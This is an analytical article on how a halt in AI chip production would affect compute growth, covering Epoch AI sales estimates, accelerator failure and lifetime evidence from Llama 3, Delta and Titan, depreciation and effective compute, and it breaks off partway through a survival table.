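# How a halt in AI chip production would affect AI progress: installed compute, accelerator lifetimes and algorithmic efficiency

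## What are the installed stock, the flow of new chips and effective compute?

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors called accelerators, or AI chips. The main kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The computing power they supply, or "compute", has grown several-fold a year since 2022. Together with better algorithms, this growth accounts for much of the recent improvement in what AI systems can do. A halt in chip production would end the supply of new accelerators but leave the existing ones running. People have discussed such a halt as a side effect of a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and as a deliberate way to slow AI down.

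If AI chip production stopped tomorrow, hardly anything would change for the first few weeks. Developers would keep running chatbots and training new models in the same data centres, and chips that had already left the factory would add some capacity. Then growth would stop. A year or so later, the industry would have less than half the compute it would otherwise have had, even though all the existing chips were still running.

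In 2022, a reader in an online discussion of Taiwan's chip industry asked whether shutting the factories would make any difference when so much compute already existed. The reader reasoned that if computing power doubled every 18 months, as a rough version of Moore's law has it, then 18 months of factory output should match everything made before, because 50% plus 25% plus 12.5% and so on adds up to 100%. The reader found this too extreme to believe, but the total computing power of accelerators now grows even faster, doubling about every nine months.

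### Output, stock and accumulated operations

Much confusion about a halt comes from running together three quantities that respond to it at different speeds.

Chip output is a flow: the computing power of the new accelerators that factories add per year. The installed stock is the computing power of all the world's working accelerators at a given time, or how many operations they can perform per second. Each year the stock *K* gains the chip output *F* and loses a share *δ*, the depreciation rate, to failure or retirement, so it changes at the rate *F* − *δK*. In a complete halt, *F* falls to zero on the first day and only the loss remains. The stock would then stay flat for years if chips were very durable, but would soon shrink if they were fragile.

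The installed stock of chips keeps running after production stops, so the total number of operations it has performed keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A single H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at its rated peak, so it would take about 8,000 years to perform that many. A million H100s would take about three days at peak, and a good deal longer in practice, because real training runs reach only part of the rated speed. Half a million would take twice as long and could produce the same model. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore still carry out a larger training run than any before by letting it run for longer, up to the point where the delay outweighs the benefit.

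If chip production stopped, the existing stock would keep running, so growth in the total computation ever performed would not slow dramatically at first. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, all the operations that accelerators have ever performed equal about 13 months of work by the present stock (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2.5). That total would double in 13 months on a frozen stock, compared with nine months if growth continued. The difference would be larger later, with the total taking 39 months to reach four times its present level on a frozen stock, compared with 18 months if growth continued.

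### How much computing power exists

A recent accelerator does many times the work of one from 2020, so the usual unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 at its rated peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database has the fullest public count. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and later added the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each type of chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. (Eight bits is a short number format, now common both in training and in inference, the running of a finished model for its users.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's A100, its flagship until 2022, counts as a little under a third of an H100, and the B200, which began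 shipping in late 2024, counts as about two and a half.

A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full power, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the average consumption of New York City, not counting the servers and buildings that house them.

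Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) updates that figure with later sales, estimating that the stock tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The newest growth figure is from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), which found that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025, so 2.6-fold growth implies about 33 million by mid-2026, provided that both counts cover the same chips. If growth continued at that pace, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

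| Date | Sold to date (million H100-equivalents) | Sold in the preceding 12 months | Share of total under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 77% |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 71% |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | about 13 | about 65% |
| Mid-2026 | about 33 | about 20 | about 62% |

The last column shows that, at every date in the table, factories had sold more computing power in the preceding twelve months than in all the years before. This follows from the growth rate alone. If output grows by a constant factor *g* each year and few chips fail or are retired, the stock grows by the same factor, and the latest year's chips make up 1 − 1/*g* of it, or 60% when *g* is 2.5. At that growth rate, a one-year halt would forgo output equal to one and a half times the stock that exists when the halt begins.

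Estimates of how fast the flow of new chips is growing depend on the starting date. Epoch AI once fitted a single trend to all quarterly sales since 2022 and got 3.3-fold growth a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). That trend includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led to a surge in demand for H100s and quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is the better guide to what a halt would interrupt now.

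It is unclear whether growth has slowed further. Epoch AI found some evidence that it has, but the evidence was not statistically significant, and Epoch noted that the data may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had started to ship its new Rubin chips but had booked no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs are some evidence against a slowdown. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, the chip designer that supplies the TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is about half of what all the makers in the database together sold in the same quarter a year earlier.

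Chip output grows because buyers spend more each year and each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud companies grows about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness improves about 30% a year. Together, those rates imply about 2.2-fold annual growth, which is close to the sales data. A halt would stop both sources of growth. Buyers could still bid up the price of existing chips, as they did in early 2026 when the hourly rental price of GPUs rose by about 30%, but they could not buy new ones, and improved designs would not be manufactured.

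### How good the estimates are

Chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial data. Its *Methodology* describes the steps for each company. Nvidia, for instance, reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI compute for its fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. For Google's chips it starts from what Google pays Broadcom, and for Huawei's it relies on outside analysts. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

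Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and, counted in the ordinary way, 3 million chips of the following generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s, so using Huang's numbers would add a little under a million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the total at that time. The small difference is reassuring, because the model relies on press reports of prices. The intervals for individual chips and quarters are wider, and in most of them the upper end is about twice the lower. The database leaves out some designers, including Intel, Microsoft and several start-ups, but they probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

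Errors in the estimated size of the stock matter less here than in most uses of the data. If the true stock were 20% larger than the estimate in every year, its growth rate would be the same, and so would the proportion of growth that a halt removes. Three other gaps between chips sold and useful computing power do matter for a halt.

#### Chips sold but not yet running

Accelerators need racks, power and cooling before they can run. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first revenue, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Sellers may also book a sale before the chip reaches its final owner, for example when it goes first to a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the typical lag is one quarter, and about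 12 million if it is two quarters.

This gap would act as a buffer in a halt. If the factories had stopped at the end of 2025, operators could still have raised their running capacity by a quarter (from 16 to 20 million) or by about two thirds (from 12 to 20 million) by installing the chips they had already bought. Capacity in use would have kept rising for three to six months after chip production stopped. The buffer also makes the effect of a halt harder to measure, because it would appear in sales figures at once but in data centres only later.

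#### Retirements

The database adds up sales without subtracting chips that have failed or been scrapped. Epoch AI justifies this by saying that accelerators generally last several years and that the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small share of it. That reasoning is sound for now, since removing every chip sold before 2024 would reduce the total of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by only about 8%.

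The same reasoning fails once production stops. Retirements are negligible today only because new sales are so much larger, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year. In a halt there would be no new sales, so only retirements would change the stock. How much it would shrink depends on how long accelerators last, which is disputed.

#### Rated peaks and real work

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic at the speed printed on the specification sheet. To serve a modern model, a chip also has to fetch from memory the model's weights and the text so far, and a large model runs across many chips that must constantly exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on operations per second.

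Li calculated from this index and the sales data that the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) rose 4.6-fold over the year in which total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better at running agents than their rated arithmetic speed suggests, so H100-equivalents understate how much each new generation adds for users of agents, and how much a halt would withhold from them.

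### Effective compute and a first estimate

AI progress also depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of computation yields. Developers raise it with better model designs, training methods and data, and it doubles when they can get the same result with half the computation. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A stock of 33 million H100-equivalents running algorithms three times as efficient as last year's provides as much effective compute as 99 million running last year's algorithms.

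The product is useful because a halt directly affects only one of its two factors, the amount of physical compute. Better training methods don't require new chips, and they improve efficiency on old and new chips alike.

If physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales since 2024, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold or 6-fold, effective compute grows by the product of the two, 7.5-fold or 15-fold a year. The two efficiency figures are published estimates based on different evidence. If physical compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 3-fold or 6-fold a year.

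Expressing the loss as a share of growth requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and count every doubling as an equal step. The natural logarithm is 0.92 for hardware's growth factor of 2.5, 1.10 for the slower algorithmic factor of 3 and 1.79 for the faster factor of 6. Hardware therefore contributes 0.92 out of 2.01, or 45% of the growth, with the slower algorithms, and 0.92 out of 2.71, or 34%, with the faster ones. On these assumptions, a halt would remove between a third and a half of the growth in effective compute, and the rest would continue.

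The effect of a halt can also be measured as a delay in reaching a given level of effective compute. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a level that would have taken 12 months to reach takes 22, a delay of ten months. If they improve 6-fold a year, it takes 18 months, a delay of six. The effect looks larger when measured by the level itself. After a year without new chips, effective compute is 60% below where it would have been at either rate of algorithmic progress, because the same factor of 2.5 is missing in both cases. A halt that leaves effective compute 60% lower can therefore also be described as reducing its growth by a third.

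The estimate depends on how fast hardware is assumed to grow. A threefold increase a year matches the growth of the whole stock in 2025, and a fourfold increase matches the growth of OpenAI's own computing power, which Epoch AI estimates roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

| Yearly growth of physical compute before the halt | Share of growth lost if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Share lost if they improve 6-fold a year |
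|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 45% | 34% |
| 3-fold | 50% | 38% |
| 4-fold | 56% | 44% |

The top row best fits the world as a whole, given the sales figures since 2024. The bottom row describes a developer that has been growing faster than the industry. It overstates the loss to the extent that the developer can still expand after a halt by renting chips that other companies now use.

These percentages are based on a constant stock of chips, so they understate the loss of growth if chips wear out. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year, for example, effective compute would grow only 2.4-fold a year where algorithms improve 3-fold, and the share of growth lost would rise from 45% to 57%. Installing the backlog of chips would reduce the loss for the first few months. Developers could also reduce it by shifting capacity from serving customers to research compute, the computation they use for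 experiments, AI research agents and training.

The weakest assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at their old pace. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If algorithmic progress slowed by half in logarithmic terms, from a 3-fold yearly gain to about 1.7-fold, the loss in the top row would rise from 45% to 73%, a larger change than any plausible revision of the sales data would produce.

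## How long do AI accelerators last?

Published figures for the life of an AI accelerator range from one year to more than eight, partly because people measure different things. Physical life is how long a chip works before it breaks for good. Economic life is how long it is profitable to run. Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. An A100 bought in 2020 and depreciated over five years had no book value left by the end of 2025. By then developers had stopped using A100s for the largest training runs, but the chip was probably still working and being rented out.

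Physical life matters most in a halt, because a chip's economic life usually ends when a better chip arrives, and a halt would prevent that. Physical life is also the hardest of the three to measure. The first H100s went into service in late 2022, so nobody has yet seen how one behaves in its fifth or sixth year, and the companies that own hundreds of thousands of them do not publish how many fail. The public evidence consists of one company's training log, the records of two scientific machines and some remarks by executives.

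### Where the "one to three years" figure comes from

The shortest estimate in circulation is a maximum of three years. Most readers saw it in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, whose headline attributes it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post quoted the architect, identified only as a "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who guessed that a chip kept very busy for a year or two would last "three years at most". The screenshot in the post looked like others that Tech Fund had credited to Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions.

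Goedecke points out that people in that position earn more if they sound confident, and that an architect who knew Google's failure rate could have given it. The architect gave only an impression, without any failure counts. In later retellings the estimate shrank further, to one or two years, or three at best.

On-the-record statements suggest that accelerators last longer. In February 2026 the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, said that AWS had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest were then more than five years old. Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, has said that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at 100% utilisation, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*.

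Neither statement includes a failure rate. Google could have eight-year-old TPUs running at full capacity even if half of that generation had failed. AWS could keep every server in service by replacing failed chips, and Goedecke raises the possibility that it has spare A100s for this. The statements do show that three years is not the maximum lifespan.

### Interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run

The most useful data on H100 failures come from Meta's 2024 account of training the largest version of Llama 3. Over 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor.

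Those two categories account for 220 interruptions among 16,384 chips, or 1.34% in 54 days. Multiplying by 365/54 gives about 9% a year. People often quote this as the rate at which H100s fail, and some extrapolate that more than a quarter of the chips would fail within three years.

However, an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has failed permanently. The GPUs in a training run of this kind work in step and exchange results after every stage, so a fault on one chip stops all 16,384. Engineers swap in a spare machine, restart from the last saved copy of the model and examine the suspect chip later. Some chips need only a reset before they go back into service. Meta's log lists the cause of each stoppage, but not how many of the 220 chips had failed permanently.

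The 9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate at which fairly new H100s failed permanently in that cluster. It could be too low for later years, because 54 days of data from early in a machine's life can't show the effects of wear.

The best evidence on how often faulty chips recover comes from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s, 320 H100s and 400 A40s, a less powerful Nvidia model. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of Delta's error logs, counting repeats of the same error within five seconds as one error. In one incident, a small control processor on a GPU stopped responding and the user's job crashed. The operators let the other jobs on that machine finish and then rebooted it. The GPU was back at work 23 hours after they began clearing the machine, though the incident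 would have counted as a GPU failure in a log like Meta's.

Many errors were milder still. The links between GPUs produced an error every 6.9 hours across the system, and in about a third of those cases the job kept running. A machine with GPUs was available 99.5% of the time on average, or down about seven minutes a day. The A100s and H100s also have spare rows of memory that can replace faulty ones, so a chip can keep working after several memory faults.

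Cui and colleagues counted errors, so their data don't give a rate of permanent failure either. Delta was also less heavily used than a commercial AI cluster. Its A100s were busy about half the time, and its H100s, which were recently installed, had an average utilisation of 20%.

### The record of the Titan supercomputer

The only record long enough to show ageing comes from a much older machine, the Titan supercomputer, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. The laboratory published the service history of every card. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. They report that Titan's GPUs needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards.

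The last of these dominates the data. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, gives the operators' account. At first the laboratory saw one GPU failure a week, or about 0.3% of the cards per year, when it had expected one a day. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at the worst point Titan was losing 12 nodes (each with one GPU) a day. Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, the machine's builder, eventually found a manufacturing fault on the card. The failing parts were resistors, not the GPU chips themselves.

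By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so the laboratory could not replace every card. Nvidia built a model to predict which cards would fail next from their age, position and exposure to heat. When failures were at their peak, its predictions were correct more than 90% of the time. The partners found or manufactured enough replacements to swap 9,500 cards by July 2017, starting with those most at risk.

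Afterwards, Titan's 9,500 newer GPUs together had about one failure a day, while the 9,188 remaining old ones had about five. That is roughly 4% a year for the new cards and 20% for the old. Both rates count failures rather than dead cards. Double-bit errors, in which two bits in the same piece of memory flip at once, can occur in a healthy card, so the staff removed a card only after it had had several.

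Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, used the same records to study the 19,319 cards that Oak Ridge first installed before 2016. They excluded the newer cards because the two batches failed through different mechanisms, so pooling them would mislead. Among the older cards, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer. The other 15,099, or 78%, are censored, meaning their records end before any failure because the laboratory removed the card or shut down Titan.

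Failures were rare in the first years and then clustered at around three and a half years. In the curve that Min and colleagues fitted to the lost connections, the risk rises with the fourth power of age, so a four-year-old card is 16 times as likely to fail in the next month as a two-year-old one. A single yearly failure rate describes this pattern poorly. The pattern also reflects a fault in one part, the resistors, and cards with better ones might never have had such a wave of failures.

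Heat also shortened the cards' lives. Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air rising from the floor, and the cards in the top cage, the hottest, failed soonest. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the laboratory's decisions to replace cards, even with defect and warranty swaps excluded. A card's age weighed about three times as heavily in favour of replacement in the hottest cage as in the coolest. The paper includes the caveat that Titan's hardware differs substantially from that of today's large AI data centres.

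### Testing the depreciation rate in GATE

Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, *GATE* (2025), assumes that the world loses compute at a rate of 0.3 a year. According to its appendix, this rate is based on the inverse of the average time Titan's GPUs lasted before failing, about 2.8 years. The inverse is 0.36, so the model's rate is a little lower than its own method gives. If chip production halted, losing half the stock would take a little over two years at a rate of 0.3 and about fourteen years at 0.05.

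The failure rate equals one divided by the mean lifetime only if the mean comes from cards tracked until they failed and the risk of failure is constant. On Titan, the risk rose steeply with age, as the fitted curve shows, and the records for most cards ended before they failed.

Suppose that ten cards start work together, one breaks after three years and the other nine are still running when the owner shuts the machine down after six. The cards have worked for 57 years between them with one failure, which is a rate of under 2% a year. Taking the inverse of the average age at failure, three years, would put the rate at a third of the cards each year, because it leaves out the nine that didn't fail. Averaging the service times of all ten would not help, because nine of them were still working when the owner turned off the power.

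The 2.8 years in *GATE* looks like an average of this kind. Titan's full record covers more than 100,000 GPU-years across more than 30,000 cards, so each card appears in it for a little over three years on average, whatever the failure rate was. The appendix also states that replacement cards installed in 2017 often lasted beyond three years, but Oak Ridge switched Titan off in the summer of 2019, when the oldest of those cards had been in service for about two and a half years.

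Dividing failures by time in service gives a very different number. The older batch had 4,220 first failures. Dividing these by all 100,000 GPU-years gives 4.2% a year, which is too low because some of those years belong to the newer batch. If the newer batch had about 11,000 cards that ran for a little over two years each, it would account for about 25,000 GPU-years, leaving 75,000 for the older batch and a failure rate of 5.6% a year.

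The survival curves in the original study are consistent with this. They account for censoring by comparing the failures at each age with the number of cards still in service at that age. By Goedecke's reading of the curves, more than 95% of the cards in the coolest cage were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the best positions in that cage and more than 60% in the worst. A loss rate of 0.3 would have left 41% working after three years. The coolest cage gives a favorable estimate, but failures in the hotter cages could not account for so large a difference, because only 22% of the whole batch has a recorded failure.

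The rate of 4% to 6% may be too low, because the laboratory removed the cards that Nvidia expected to fail next, and those cards count as survivors up to the day of their removal. The public data also cover only two kinds of failure. The rate may also be too high as a measure of lost cards, because it is based on first failures, which often left a card usable. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) note in *SSH-Net* that a GPU on Titan could fail several times, and they too use only the first failure.

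Counting all 9,500 cards replaced by July 2017 as dead gives a crude upper limit of 11% a year on the failure rate of Titan's GPUs, which had by then run for about four and a half years, or 84,000 GPU-years. The rate rises to about 25%, close to 30%, only when the count is limited to the two years from mid-2015 to mid-2017, when the resistors were failing, and every card removed in that time is assumed to have been unusable.

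| Evidence | Yearly rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, first years | 0.3% | GPU failures |
| Titan, newer cards after July 2017 | 4% | GPU failures, some of them repeats |
| Titan, older cards, whole record | 4% to 6% | first failures |
| Llama 3 run, H100s | 9% | interruptions due to GPUs or their memory |
| Titan, to July 2017 | 11% | all replacements, including healthy cards |
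| Titan, older cards after July 2017 | 20% | GPU failures, some of them repeats |
| GATE | 30% | inverse of a mean life of 2.8 years |

This evidence best supports a physical loss of about 5% a year for designs without a serious defect, with 10% as a cautious figure. *GATE* presents its rate of 0.3 as a failure rate, but it would be easier to defend as the rate at which owners discard working chips for better ones.

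The reasons to lean towards 10% are that today's accelerators use more power and have more parts that can fail. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with 235 for the K20X GPUs in Titan, where heat was the main cause of early failure. Liquid cooling, now common for the newest chips, is a reason to lean lower. Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. This is weak evidence, but it falls in the same range.

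The 20% row covers a different risk, a flaw shared by many chips that appears only after years of use. Titan's older cards seemed highly reliable for more than two years before an inexpensive component began to fail across the machine. Nvidia sells millions of copies of each design, so a similar flaw in a current generation could affect many chips. It might not have appeared yet, because most of the current stock is under two years old.

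### Economic life

Owners scrap many chips that still work. Oak Ridge could have kept its Titan supercomputer running after 2019, but by then it had Summit, which had 27,648 newer GPUs and more than seven times Titan's peak speed. The lab preferred to spend its money and staff time on Summit.

Electricity costs alone are seldom reason enough to retire an accelerator. An H100 draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 11 cents an hour, while H100s were renting for around two dollars an hour at the end of 2025. The rent also has to cover buildings, staff and networks, but it could fall a long way before switching the chip off saved money.

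Operators retire old chips to free space and power for newer ones. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, a Blackwell chip said to use twice the power of an A100 and do five times the work. On those figures, an operator with a fixed supply of electricity can get two and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s with B100s, even if every A100 is still profitable. How soon replacement pays off depends on how fast new chips improve, what they cost and whether the operator can find power elsewhere.

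The best measurement of accelerators' economic life covers only their most demanding use, training frontier models. Epoch AI looked at 149 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and identified the last one trained on each chip design. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards that no longer appear to be used for frontier training, the median time from the chip's release to its last frontier model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For seven earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years. A design counted as finished if no frontier model had used it for seven months, a gap that had rarely occurred between two frontier runs on the same chip.

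The 3.9-year figure is based on a small sample of five designs, and it counts from the date each design went on sale. An A100 delivered in 2023 was used for frontier training for a much shorter time than one delivered in 2020. The measured period ends when a developer publishes the model, weeks or months after training ended. Chips no longer used for frontier training usually go on to smaller training runs, experiments or serving customers, so the figure doesn't measure their full working life.

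### Accounting life

When a company buys servers, it deducts their cost from profit gradually over an assumed useful life. Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened that life from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, and CoreWeave also uses six. In January 2025, two of the biggest buyers changed their estimates in opposite directions. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta raised its figure to five and a half years, which it expected to lower that year's depreciation charge by about $2.9 billion.

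The depreciation schedule greatly affects reported profit but does not affect the machines themselves. Depreciating $60 billion of servers reduces annual profit by $10 billion over six years, or by $20 billion over three. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgage debt before the 2008 crash, argued that the cloud companies were using long schedules to inflate their reported earnings. He thought the equipment could not hold its value for five or six years because Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

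Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they find them useful, and that A100s were still running at high utilisation.

The two sides disagree about how much a chip will earn in its fourth, fifth and sixth years, but largely agree about when it will break. Rental prices in 2026 have favoured the longer schedules. GPU rents rose early in the year, and customers still rented A100s. If three years were the right figure, H100s from 2023 should have been close to worthless by 2026.

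Those prices reflected a shortage, which could end. Burry's argument is about the years when the much larger deliveries of 2025 and 2026 will compete with whatever Nvidia sells in 2028. If factories keep multiplying their output and demand falters, older chips could lose their value quickly. The sceptics would then be right about the accounts even if every chip still worked.

### What a halt changes

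Everything that shortens economic life in these examples depends on the supply of new chips. In a halt, the operator with A100s and a fixed supply of power would have no B100s to replace them with. Data centres under construction when the halt began would have electricity and floor space but no new chips to install. Scarcity would raise rents and widen the margin over running costs. Owners would therefore keep almost any accelerator that still worked, so economic life would move closer to physical life.

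Goedecke argues that if AI investment collapsed, companies short of cash would keep running the H100s and B300s they already own for six years or longer. A halt in chip production would do more to extend the use of old chips, because after an investment collapse anyone with money could still buy new ones, and chip rental prices would probably fall.

Keeping old chips running would add little compute at first, because chips from before 2024 are a small part of the stock. It would matter more after three or four years, when owners would otherwise have begun to retire the huge number of chips delivered in 2025 and 2026. Some old chips would also be awkward to use. The A100, for example, has no hardware for the 8-bit floating-point format in which developers now train and run many models, and its memory is small by current standards. An old chip would still be worth running as long as it did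 useful work with power that had no better use.

A halt would also make it harder to keep accelerators running, because owners depend on a supply of parts. Today, when an accelerator fails under warranty, the manufacturer replaces it with one from current production, and the owner loses only a few days of use. A halt would end these replacements, so each failure would permanently reduce the owner's capacity.

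Memory would be a particular problem, since it accounted for a third of the GPU-related interruptions in Meta's log. The high-bandwidth memory in an H100 is sealed in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot replace it separately. If the chip runs out of spare rows, the owner has to replace the whole module, and making new modules requires both a memory factory and an advanced packaging plant. Fans, power supplies, cables and resistors come from many other factories, which might keep running if the halt covered only advanced chips.

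Thousands of cards in Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer were failing after the production line had closed, but the partners still found or made 9,500 replacements, about half of what the machine needed. The GPU chips on the dead cards were sound, but the faulty component was hard to replace, and the laboratory did not attempt large-scale repairs. An owner who could not buy new accelerators would have far more reason to pay for such repairs, or to use parts from one broken server to fix another.

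Owners could also reduce failures by using the chips less, as the architect behind the three-year claim suggested. Modestly lowering clock speed and temperature would probably help too, judging by the difference between Titan's cages. But with each of these measures, owners would give up computing now, when rents are highest, to have more later, and a developer racing its rivals might run its chips harder instead.

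Large training runs also need spare GPUs. Cui and colleagues estimate from Delta's outages that a large system would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than its jobs use to keep running through failures. Developers can buy these spares today, but if chip production stopped, they would have to set aside some of the GPUs they already had.

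## How fast does the stock shrink when production stops?

In the first year of a complete halt, the world would probably lose no more than a tenth of its AI computing power. Losses in the fourth and fifth years are much harder to predict. If chips fail at a steady rate, the stock would keep shrinking slowly. But most of today's chips are about the same age, so if chips tend to wear out at a certain age, most of the stock could fail within the same year or two.

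### The inventory equation

Statistical offices have a similar problem with lorries and machine tools. They know roughly how many a country buys each year, but nobody counts how many are still in use. So they add up past purchases and subtract an estimate of what owners have scrapped. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a handbook for national statisticians, calls this the perpetual inventory method and describes it as by far the most common approach. For AI chips, the equation is

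dK/dt = F − δK

As before, *K* is the installed stock, *F* is chip output (economists call this investment and usually write it as *I*) and *δ* is the depreciation rate. The stock's rate of change is dK/dt, with time *t* in years. With a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents and a *δ* of 0.05, depreciation removes 1.65 million a year.

*GATE* uses the same equation but splits *F* into two factors, the money spent on new hardware and the computing power each dollar buys. Better chip designs raise only the second factor, so they don't improve chips already installed.

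Chips suit this method because they don't slow down with age. The OECD manual uses the term "one-hoss shay", after a carriage in a nineteenth-century American poem, for an asset that works at full efficiency until it fails. A working H100 performs as many operations per second in its fourth year as in its first, so it still counts as one H100-equivalent. Obsolescence lowers its price but not its speed, so we only need to track how many chips survive.

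In a complete halt, *F* is zero and the solution is K(t) = K₀e^(−δt), where K₀ is the stock on the day production stops. An annual loss rate of δ = 0.3 leaves 74% of the stock after a year, not 70%, because fewer chips are left to fail as the stock shrinks.

### A stock about one year old

Suppose output has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and owners have retired very few chips. The stock was 40% of its present size a year ago, so 60% of today's stock is under one year old. The same calculation shows that 84% is under two and 94% is under three. The average age is one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 13 months.

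The real stock is younger still. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 0.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2023 and 3.6 million by mid-2024. The total was roughly 33 million by mid-2026, so 89% of the computing power sold by then was under two years old and 98% was under three. The difference comes from the boom of 2023, when sales grew much faster than 2.5-fold, making older chips a tiny share of the total. The estimates leave out Nvidia's sales before 2022 and some other makers' sales before 2024, but these were too small to change the percentages much.

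Nvidia's installed computing power has more than doubled every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and each new flagship chip has made up most of it within three years.

The stock would age quickly after a halt. If production had stopped in mid-2026, every working chip would be at least three years old by mid-2029, and nearly all would be no older than six. Current designs have the shortest track record at these ages.

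### Steady failure or a fixed life

One simple assumption is that chips fail at a constant rate whatever their age, so the age of the stock doesn't affect how fast it shrinks. At 9% a year, the rate people often derive from Meta's Llama 3 training run, 76% of the stock would survive three years. *GATE* assumes 30% a year, which would leave 41%.

The opposite assumption is that every chip works for exactly five years and then dies. The chips that survive *t* years into a halt are those that were younger than 5 − *t* years when it began. After three years, for example, only chips that were under two years old at the start are still running. With 2.5-fold growth before the halt, the surviving share is

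(1 − 2.5^(−(5−t))) / (1 − 2.5^(−5))

The denominator is slightly below one because the stock contains no chips over five years old when the halt begins.

| Pattern of loss | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5% a year | 95% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 78% |
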